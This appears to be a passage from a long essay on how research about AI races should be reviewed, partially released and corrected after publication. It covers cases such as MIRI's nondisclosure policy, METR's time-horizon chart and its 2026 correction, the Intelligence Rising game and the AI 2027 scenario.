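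*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a third LessWrong post, argues that this concedes too little. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and lack of funding already hold dissenters back, and that a general principle of conformity would hold them back further. It concludes that people who want someone to stay silent should point to a specific harm.

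One commenter objects that some of the best-known dissenters did not share the aims of the people they defied. Galileo and the Church, for example, disagreed about more than the likely effects of publishing. The unilateralist's curse concerns people who want the same thing but differ about how to get it. That describes most researchers on AI races fairly well, but not an employee who learns that her company has secretly cut its safety tests. Her colleagues may own shares in the company, so their silence is much weaker evidence that she should keep quiet too.

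The post's requirement to name a specific harm is still a good rule for reviewers. "This might be an information hazard" is too vague for an author to answer. If the reviewer says that Alder's board meets in three weeks and will probably use the estimate to justify shorter tests, the author can find out whether that is true.

### Five forms of review

Researchers can get a second opinion in several ways, from an informal chat to a formal committee.

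| Form of review | Who decides | What triggers it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague outside the project | The author, after hearing the advice | The author asks | The colleague shares her assumptions, or she ignores the advice. |
| A named reviewer who can delay release | The reviewer, until a fixed date | Any draft, or any on a listed subject | The reviewer lacks the expertise or is afraid to use the power. |
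| An organisation's publication policy | A manager or committee | A result that the policy covers | The policy covers technical results but not strategic ones. |
| A funder's question about possible harm | The funder | A grant application | The applicant writes whatever seems least likely to cost her the grant. |
| University or conference review | An ethics board or the conference's reviewers | A study with human participants, or a submitted paper | The reviewers look for other kinds of harm, or see the paper too late. |

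Asking a colleague is quick and easy, but the author chooses whom to ask and when to stop asking. If a finding is worth −1 and she consults three people in turn until one approves, she has a 40% chance of getting a wrong approval. She can avoid this by choosing her reviewers in advance and counting all their answers. Someone who had worked in a company's policy team would probably notice the sentence in the treaty report that calls smaller models safe, which another treaty expert might overlook.

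Colleagues may also lack a common standard. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an EA Forum post about researchers who study biological threats, reports that even senior professionals may disagree about what counts as an information hazard. This makes it hard for junior people to learn what they can say. An institute could reduce the problem by keeping a private file of past decisions and the reasons for each.

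A reviewer who can delay a paper can act on a doubt without proving that the paper is dangerous. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a decision to withhold information can be reversed, but a release can't. Waiting often does little harm. In the favourable case for the Birch estimate, publishing lowers the risk of disaster by 0.015 percentage points over two years, so a two-month delay loses about 0.001 points of that reduction. In the unfavourable case, publishing raises the risk by 0.026 points. The delay is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 5% chance that it reveals the unfavourable case in time to stop the paper.

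That calculation fails if governments are due to meet during the two months, because the paper would miss the decision it was meant to inform. The delay also needs an end date, because a reviewer who can keep renewing it can in effect veto the paper. The reviewer shouldn't depend on the author for promotion or funding, or they may be unable to use their power in practice.

An organisation's policy sets the default, which matters most when people disagree or have no time to think. Wasil and colleagues recommend that companies developing advanced AI set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards, with members from their safety and security teams, and use questionnaires before they publish findings or share models. The companies would store findings in private repositories that record the date, much as journals would have done under Szilard's plan.

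These proposals are for companies that build AI, not for institutes that study them. But Wasil and colleagues count hype and race dynamics among the harms, so a questionnaire based on their work could also cover some strategic findings. Existing rules can be narrower. According to the same review, Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it wanted to avoid speeding up progress. That reason applies to a better training method, but it doesn't obviously apply to a forecast of when a rival will catch up.

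Even when each organisation has a good policy, a harmful finding is more likely to be released if several organisations hold it. Suppose that ten institutes hold the finding and each lets five independent reviewers vote on whether to release it. Each institute has only a 3% chance of releasing it, but there is a 27% chance that at least one of them does. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about national laws, since the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

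A whole field can sometimes close this gap. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. Such an agreement would be harder to write for research on AI races, because an experiment with DNA is much easier to define than a finding that might make a competitor hurry.

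A funder can ask about harm before the work begins, when changing the plan takes little effort. The treaty report could have left out its list of a data centre's weak points at that stage, before any work had gone into it. A funder may also see applications from several groups and notice that they all plan to measure the same gap. But the funder has to judge the project before anyone knows the result. The analyst can't say in her application whether Birch is three months behind Alder or three years, and in the race models those two findings can have opposite effects. A funder should therefore ask again before publication, while it still has a payment to make.

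University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research. A board may never review a model of an AI race, because the model has no participants. A war game has participants, but the board would probably ask whether they had consented, not what a foreign ministry might learn from the report.

Conference reviewers see a paper only when it is finished, and editors usually choose them for their technical knowledge. The paper may also already be public by the time they review it. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that AI researchers routinely posted their papers in an open online repository before any peer review. A conference can reject such a paper, but readers will still have it, and the author can submit it elsewhere.

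Journals can screen papers more effectively when they work together and do it before anyone has posted the papers. Bostrom and colleagues describe a group of scientific journals that published two studies some people thought could help make biological weapons. The journals then agreed to look for papers that were especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. A similar agreement about AI races would have to include think tanks and forums, since much strategic research never goes to a journal.

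### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published Grace's study of Szilard three years earlier, stopped publishing most of its results. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Under it, results would stay inside the institute unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness in potentially dangerous research.

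MIRI was trying to understand how to build AI that reliably does what people want, and it couldn't tell in advance whether its ideas would also help people build more powerful AI. It gives two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make the calculation faster, so an idea like that would be safe to share widely. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. The dangers of an idea like this might take years to appear, so MIRI wanted the option of waiting before sharing its ideas.

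The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Some had been avoiding whole lines of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether the results would be safe to publish. At retreats where everyone knew ideas would stay private, they reported thinking more freely. MIRI adds that outsiders got little from its half-formed ideas, and that explaining them took time away from research.

MIRI expected the drawbacks to be substantial. Recruiting would be harder, outside scientists could give less feedback, and donors would find it harder to judge the work. Some of its closed sessions had a stricter rule, which allowed participants to share ideas outside the session only with everyone's active support. That rule gives each participant a veto, which in the five-person example blocks 58% of the findings worth releasing.

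The policy's wording covers most results of any kind, but the reasons given for it concern technical ideas that could help someone build AI. They give no guidance on handling a finding that could make a government hurry. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the institute's leaders had concluded by the end of 2020 that the research effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The gap in the policy matters more now because the institute turned in 2023 to policy and public communication, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

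The update describes candid communication as a good default, so the institute is now open by default about its strategic arguments, although it made secrecy the default for its technical research. The difference is sensible, because governments won't agree to a halt if nobody tells them why they should. But a warning that such AI may be only a few years away can also convince an official that his own country should build it first, and a rule designed to contain technical ideas would not prevent that.

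The research effort has ended, but outsiders still can't scrutinise it properly. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a reader asked for a list of past projects and their costs, including at least the hours spent on any that were too dangerous to describe. An employee replied that the institute had adopted closed-by-default research "years ago", but that people overestimated how much it had withheld for safety reasons. He said it published no full list of outputs and budgets because it preferred donors who would support unusual projects without a detailed case for each one, not because of secrecy. He still thought the failed research effort had been the right bet. He may be right, but people who never saw the work have little basis for judging.

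### Whether review changes anything

ARC Evals shortened the report on its AI agents after readers of a draft raised concerns, so reviewers can influence a paper without a formal veto if its authors are willing to listen. The change alone doesn't establish that the shorter version was safer, because that depends on what readers would have done with the removed pages.

The evidence that MIRI's policy improved its research is weaker. The people who said they thought more freely at closed retreats belonged to the institute that was adopting the policy, and they may have felt freer without having better ideas. The failure of the research effort doesn't show that secrecy hurt it, either. The employee who defended the effort described it as an ambitious project based on a speculative idea, and such projects often fail even when the research is done openly.

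An institute could get better evidence of whether outside review changes papers by picking half of its drafts at random for review. It would save every first draft and later ask people who don't know which drafts were reviewed to compare the first and final versions. If the reviewed papers gained only a paragraph about possible harms, while their titles, summaries and appendices stayed the same, the review would have become a formality.

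An institute could also test its reviewers. *A Treaty Before 2030* has six known problems, so the institute could give the report to two reviewers without telling them about the problems and record which ones each finds. If each finds three and their errors are independent, together they should find four or five. If both find the same three, the second reviewer has added nothing, and the institute should look for someone with a different background.

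## Choosing what to release, and correcting it afterwards

Authors often have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A good reviewer of *A Treaty Before 2030*, for example, would ask the authors to cut the list of a data centre's weak points and publish the rest. Wasil and colleagues say the same of AI companies, which make separate decisions about what to share, with whom and when. A company can describe what a model can do without releasing the model, let screened applicants use it before the public does, or release weaker versions first.

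### Between silence and full publication

The table compares six options for an author with a strategic finding.

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the question | Nobody learns the answer, including the author. | Nobody can use the answer to prepare. | A conversation or grant application gives someone else the idea. |
| Briefing a few decision-makers | Competitors don't read the finding straight away. | Outsiders can't correct it. | Someone repeats the conclusion without its conditions. |
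| Circulating a draft | Careless wording reaches reviewers before it reaches the public. | Review takes weeks. | A recipient forwards the file, and people go on quoting it after the authors have fixed it. |
| Delaying | The finding comes too late to affect a dangerous decision. | It may also come too late for a good one. | A colleague mentions it, or another group publishes. |
| Leaving out numbers or operational detail | Readers can't copy a plan or use a measurement to go faster. | Nobody can check the result fully. | Readers work out what is missing from what remains. |
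| Publishing with the assumptions beside the headline | Careful readers don't mistake an assumption for a result. | The headline is longer and attracts fewer people. | Other people quote the headline alone. |

Dropping a question works best before anyone knows the answer. The treaty report's argument doesn't depend on how much algorithms contribute to progress, so its writers could decide at the start not to measure this. If they measure it first and drop it later, several people will already know the result.

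A finding can leak even if the analyst briefs only a few people. If each of them has an independent 5% chance of repeating it, the chance that it gets out is 14% after she briefs three people and 46% after she briefs twelve. They will mostly repeat the conclusion, because "Birch is only three months behind" is easier to remember than how she measured it. She would then have to defend a number in public without having published her evidence, so she should write the public version before the first meeting. The people she briefs also have to take her word for the finding. Modeling Cooperation says its upcoming research will look at this problem, including how to make early warnings about AI risks more credible.

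Leaving a number out protects it only if readers can't work it out from other figures. Suppose chips account for 45% of the progress in the treaty report's chart, algorithms for 40% and data for 15%, and the authors publish only the 45%. Readers can work out that algorithms and data together account for 55%, but not how to divide it. If another group then publishes the 15% for data, readers can subtract it from 55% to get the 40% for algorithms. The authors should therefore check what others have published before relying on an omission.

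The report should still include the payoffs in its game-theory appendix. The authors invented those payoffs, so publishing them wouldn't help a competitor, and readers need them to see why the model favours a treaty. It makes sense to withhold a measurement that someone could exploit, but leaving out an assumption only makes a weak result look stronger.

Since a release can't be reversed, an author who is unsure should start with the more restricted form. Wasil and colleagues add that trying to hide information after its release might make matters worse.

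Researchers can also combine these options for different readers of the same work. The treaty report could include the argument for a limit on computing power in its public version, add a fuller chapter on enforcement for negotiators, and leave the weak points out of every version. Negotiators would lose very little, and nobody would have to keep a list of targets secret.

Most formal advice on partial release concerns technical AI research. Partnership on AI consulted people across the AI research community, then made six recommendations for responsible publication in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Its *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* explains that the aim was to keep the benefits of new research while reducing harm from malicious use, accidents and other unintended consequences. The field was already becoming less open when Wasil and colleagues wrote their review. They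 cite Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who suggested that the AI industry might need to end its culture of publishing findings openly.

Governments have since begun to regulate the companies that this advice addressed. In January 2026 METR published a guide for those companies' staff covering California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice, all of which apply to developers of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. These rules do not directly replace advice on which papers to publish. An institute that only forecasts or models a race still has to write its own policy, and the older advice is a reasonable place to start.

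### Teaching a chosen audience with a game

The workshop game *Intelligence Rising* is a kind of briefing on AI competition that has reached about 1,000 people over five years. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge explains on its *Intelligence Rising* page that players take the parts of elected officials, their AI advisers and the heads of technology firms. The organisers want present and future decision-makers to experience the tensions and risks of a highly competitive environment. According to Modeling Cooperation, players should also come to understand intuitively what can be done about the competition.

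The version the designers built in 2019 has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI technologies to research. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have done, and the facilitator then works out the results. A team that wants to slow down therefore has to guess whether its rivals will do the same.

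Releasing research as a game has some advantages over releasing it as a paper. Players don't leave with a headline number to quote, and a facilitator can correct misunderstandings on the spot. But games are slow to run. The 43 games reported in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) took almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours each.

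For that analysis, a specialist in drawing out expert judgements questioned the game's three senior facilitators about what they had seen between September 2020 and July 2024. They concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was often very important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

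These judgements come from three people who helped to design the game, which puts players in conditions that resemble a race. The game can show how people behave under those conditions, but not whether real governments and companies face them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are fairly careful about this and describe the game as mainly a teaching tool. But Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) told readers that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, which is a much stronger claim. Although the organisers can choose who plays, they have no control over who reads about the game or how journalists describe it.

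It is also unclear what the players learn. Two officials could both develop an intuitive grasp of AI competition from the same game and still draw opposite conclusions. One may watch a race end in disaster and want a treaty, while the other may watch an agreement collapse and decide that his country can depend only on being first.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reported preliminary findings, after more than 30 events, that role-play was promising for training people to think about AI. Five years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues said that evaluations of the role-play game's effect on participants were forthcoming. Neither paper tests whether players leave more or less inclined to race, and no such test has been found elsewhere.

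The organisers could run a randomised trial by inviting a random half of the people on a waiting list to play now and the other half to play later. A few months after the first games, they would ask both groups how they would respond to news that a rival was three months behind. Suppose 40% of those still waiting would cut testing, compared with 30% of those who had played. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an ordinary statistical test would need about 350 people in each group, or three and a half years of workshops at the past rate. It would need more people if those who played together influenced one another's answers. A smaller trial could detect a larger effect, and even an uncertain result would be better than relying on the facilitators' impressions.

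### What happened to METR's time horizons

METR publishes its measurements of AI systems publicly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives current and older figures, along with the analysis code and raw data. It is a good case for studying what happens after a release, because METR stated many of the measurements' limits and readers still overlooked them.

METR has each AI model attempt about 230 tasks, usually several times each, and records whether it succeeds. It then fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has an even chance of success, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

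Suppose *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model then succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person about an hour and ten minutes, and 70% of three-hour tasks. If a manager heard "12 hours" and gave the model a day's work, it would fail about half the time.

In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, says one mistake he often sees is applying a result about software to everything. A follow-up study found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model with a two-hour horizon for software might manage only one to three minutes. Marcus observed in *The latest AI scaling graph* that people posting about the paper on social media made claims about tasks in general, which the paper itself did not. The Star reports that some chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole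 departments, which the chart doesn't measure.

For research on races, the most worrying mistake would be using the chart to decide who is ahead. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A three-month lead like Alder's would mean a horizon about 38% longer at the long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months. It would mean a horizon about 80% longer at the faster pace Kwa reports for the nine months before his note, when horizons grew about sixfold. Both differences are small compared with that interval. Kwa says comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the individual figures, but that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

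Another critic objects to such comparisons because they rest on so few tasks. Frontier models' horizons rose from one hour to four during 2025, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in that range. It warns against drawing large conclusions from them, including about the United States and China. The chart is much better evidence that AI has improved quickly over several years, the result Kwa still defends.

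#### Whether the chart speeds up development

A co-author of the original paper has said that if the chart were driving development, companies would ask METR how to make their models better at working independently, customers would choose suppliers by time horizon, and company plans would set a target for the next few months. The co-author compares this with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, which probably sped up progress by helping firms plan for the next generation.

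These signs would be useful evidence, but they could miss some kinds of influence. The Star's report that OpenAI and Anthropic competed to beat each other's scores suggests that developers care about the chart even if they don't plan around it. Someone could also invest in AI because of the chart without ever contacting METR.

METR made some choices that may have reduced the pressure. It didn't colour the models by company, publish a leaderboard or release many of its tasks, and it discussed risks in several parts of the paper. These choices probably had a modest effect, because readers could still compare companies by looking up who made each model. But METR gave up very little by making them, so they are worth copying.

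#### Finding and explaining an error

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its method had included a penalty that pulled the slope, β, towards zero and made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve puts the 50% point at a longer task length. For example, if a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 8.4 hours when β is 0.65 and 10.1 hours, about 20% longer, when β is 0.6.

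The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) followed on 20 March, explaining the error and testing how much other reasonable modelling choices would change the results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | Up to 20% shorter for recent models |
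| Fitting another reasonable curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Allowing for errors in the estimated length of tasks | Perhaps 30% shorter for frontier models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR recalculated the model's time horizon as if it had passed them all, the result fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. So a model that did better on these short tasks would have scored worse on the headline measure.

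METR handled this correction well by giving the size of the error, identifying the models it affected most, and looking for similar problems. A 20% reduction amounts to about two months of progress on the long-run trend. That should hardly change anyone's view of the next decade, but it could easily reverse a claim about which of two close rivals is ahead.

Publishing the data also lets outsiders look for errors. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the data, and a statistician who works with METR replied that the reanalysis had handled one of the main calculations correctly. Transformer's harsher *Against the METR graph* says METR was open about its unrealistic tasks but less open about measuring human times on a very small and biased sample of people.

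A corrected web page helps only readers who return to it. An investor who has already used an older figure in a presentation may never see the change, and there is no evidence here of how many readers saw it. Some METR staff have tried to reach people in other ways. Thompson, who writes a newsletter, quotes METR's Sydney Von Arx telling MIT Technology Review that there are "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph".

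METR has also warned that its later figures are less reliable, because the best models now succeed at most of its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured how long people took for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Readers could therefore learn little from a headline that a model has reached 20 hours about how it compares with a rival at 17.

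### A race scenario and its readers

In April 2025 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. According to Inference Magazine's article of the same name, by September 2027 in the story AI does all AI research, and progress is 50 times faster than when the story appeared. The United States and China both nationalise their AI efforts and race to build systems that can improve themselves. After a whistle-blower talks to the New York Times, a US oversight committee has to decide what to do, and the story splits into two endings, Race and Slowdown.

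Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021 without finishing the story. He saw *AI 2027* partly as keeping a promise to finish it. He has also said he hoped including the Slowdown ending would help readers respond in a healthy way.

#### Whether the story could encourage a race

The scenario could encourage a race in at least two of the ways described earlier. It makes the prize look enormous, and it shows in detail how a government might take over its AI companies. An official who finds it convincing may want to start before China does.

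The Slowdown ending gives that official another option, but only if he believes it could happen. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an admirer of the scenario calls Race the only realistic path and says that Slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". A reader who agrees might decide that nobody should build such systems, or that slowing down won't work and his country had better win. An author who offers a safer ending should therefore ask a few sceptical readers whether they find it plausible.

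Readers raised this kind of objection soon after publication. The jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* lists self-fulfilling prophecies among its topics. In the comments on Sergey's *LessDoom* response to the scenario, a reader disputes the idea that American laboratories shouldn't slow down because Chinese ones would then win. The reader argues that speeding up in a race gives the other side a reason to speed up too.

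AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* addresses a different version of the objection, the fear that AI systems trained on stories about evil AI will learn to behave like the characters. The worry about racing concerns people, such as ministers and company directors, so evidence about how AI systems learn from text can't settle it.

The scenario reached people beyond AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media, reactions, criticism* lists interviews with the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Some officials probably listen to these programmes. But the interviews don't show that anyone changed a plan, and no evidence given here connects the scenario to a government's decision to speed up or slow down.

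A report that warns of a race but also makes a specific request of governments might carry less of this risk. In July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan that warns of a dangerous race to superintelligence and calls for an international deal between the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Whether officials think these requests are feasible matters as much as it did for the Slowdown ending.

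#### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* has a year in its title, which encourages readers to check it against events. Its authors have made some of those checks formal by asking sceptics to bet against them. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI will not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, with another person as judge. Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario will prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*.

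The even bet with Basch is worth taking only if the authors think the milestone will more likely than not be reached by the end of 2028, a year later than a hurried reader might expect from the title. Opponents of AI regulation could cite that title in 2028 as a failed prediction, even if its defenders are right that a vaguer one would have attracted less attention.

The AI Futures Project also revised its timeline forecasts in April 2026, taking the doubling time of METR's horizons to be about four to four and a half months. Forecasts like these depend heavily on assumptions about how the trend will continue. Kwa notes that a single parameter in the project's timelines model, for how much easier or harder each further doubling becomes, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. He adds that there is little data on this parameter. If METR corrects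 its figures, the forecasters who use them may therefore have to correct their forecasts, and so may anyone who quotes those forecasts.

When a scenario's dates prove wrong, researchers can say so and use the actual pace of progress to give readers new ones. Suppose a scenario expects AI to reach a certain score after 12 months, but it takes 16. Progress has gone at 75% of the expected pace, so an event that the scenario places 12 months later should take another 16 months if nothing else changes.

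The scenario's political forecasts need a separate grade from its technical ones. If AI advances on schedule but neither government nationalises its companies, the scenario will have been right about the technology and wrong about the race. A single grade would hide this, although the political forecasts matter most to an official deciding whether to trust a rival. As of October 2026, the scenario's most dramatic events were still in the future, so nobody can yet give either part a final grade.

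### Following a finding after release

METR's list of misreadings appeared about nine months after its original paper. An author can write much of such a list before publishing, because reviewers will usually have made some of the mistakes already. The analyst who measured the gap between Alder and Birch might ask five people to read her summary and explain it from memory. If two of them say that Birch is about to overtake Alder, she should say in the summary itself that she measured the present gap and didn't predict whether it would close.

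She also needs to decide where to look after publication. Academic citations are easy to find, but they come slowly and rarely show what a company or government does, so she should also search committee reports, submissions to public consultations, official strategies, investors' newsletters and companies' published plans. A search a month after release would catch early mistakes in the press, but policy documents may take a year or more to appear.

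To find errors in how others report her work, the researcher has to search for the claim as well as her own name, and for the wrong version of it that she expected. An investors' newsletter might misreport her finding as "Birch will catch up by March", and a parliamentary committee might then cite the newsletter without naming her.

When she finds an error, she should correct it where people are reading it. Suppose 1,000 people read her original page and 20,000 read the newsletter. A note on her page reaches 100 people if a tenth of its readers return, while a correction in the next newsletter reaches 10,000 if half of its readers open it. But the committee may matter more than either group because it is about to make a decision, so she should write to its staff first, with a short correction that they can put straight into their report.

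Correcting her own error needs more care, because the correction reveals new information. Suppose she rechecks her data and finds that the gap is one month instead of three. Based on the race models, publishing the new figure could make Alder cut its precautions further. But if she left the old figure in place, she would be knowingly misleading everyone who relies on it. She could withdraw the old figure at once, say that it was unreliable, and ask her reviewers whether to publish the new one. Readers might try to guess whether the real gap is larger or smaller, so that decision shouldn't take long.

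She should keep the original version available and clearly mark it as superseded, with the date and the reason. If she only replaces the number, someone who quoted the old one will look careless or dishonest, and nobody will be able to trace how the mistake spread. METR avoids this by keeping its older time-horizon estimates on the same page as the current ones, with a label and date for each version.

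Finally, she should keep a record of what she expected and what happened.

| Time | What she found | What she did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Two of five test readers thought Birch was about to overtake Alder. | She added a sentence to the summary. | In a second test, one of five did. |
| Month 1 | A newsletter said Birch would catch up by March. | She sent its editor a correction. | The next issue printed it. |
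| Month 4 | A committee's draft report repeated the newsletter's claim. | She wrote to the committee's staff. | They removed the claim. |
| Month 12 | Birch's published plan mentioned a three-month gap. | She asked a contact there where the figure came from. | It came from Birch's own staff. |
| Month 24 | She found no other use in a policy or company plan. | She recorded where she had looked. | She set a date to look again. |

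The month 12 entry could easily have looked like evidence of influence if she hadn't asked. The month 24 entry is just as useful, because records like it would give an institute the sample of ordinary papers that historians lack.
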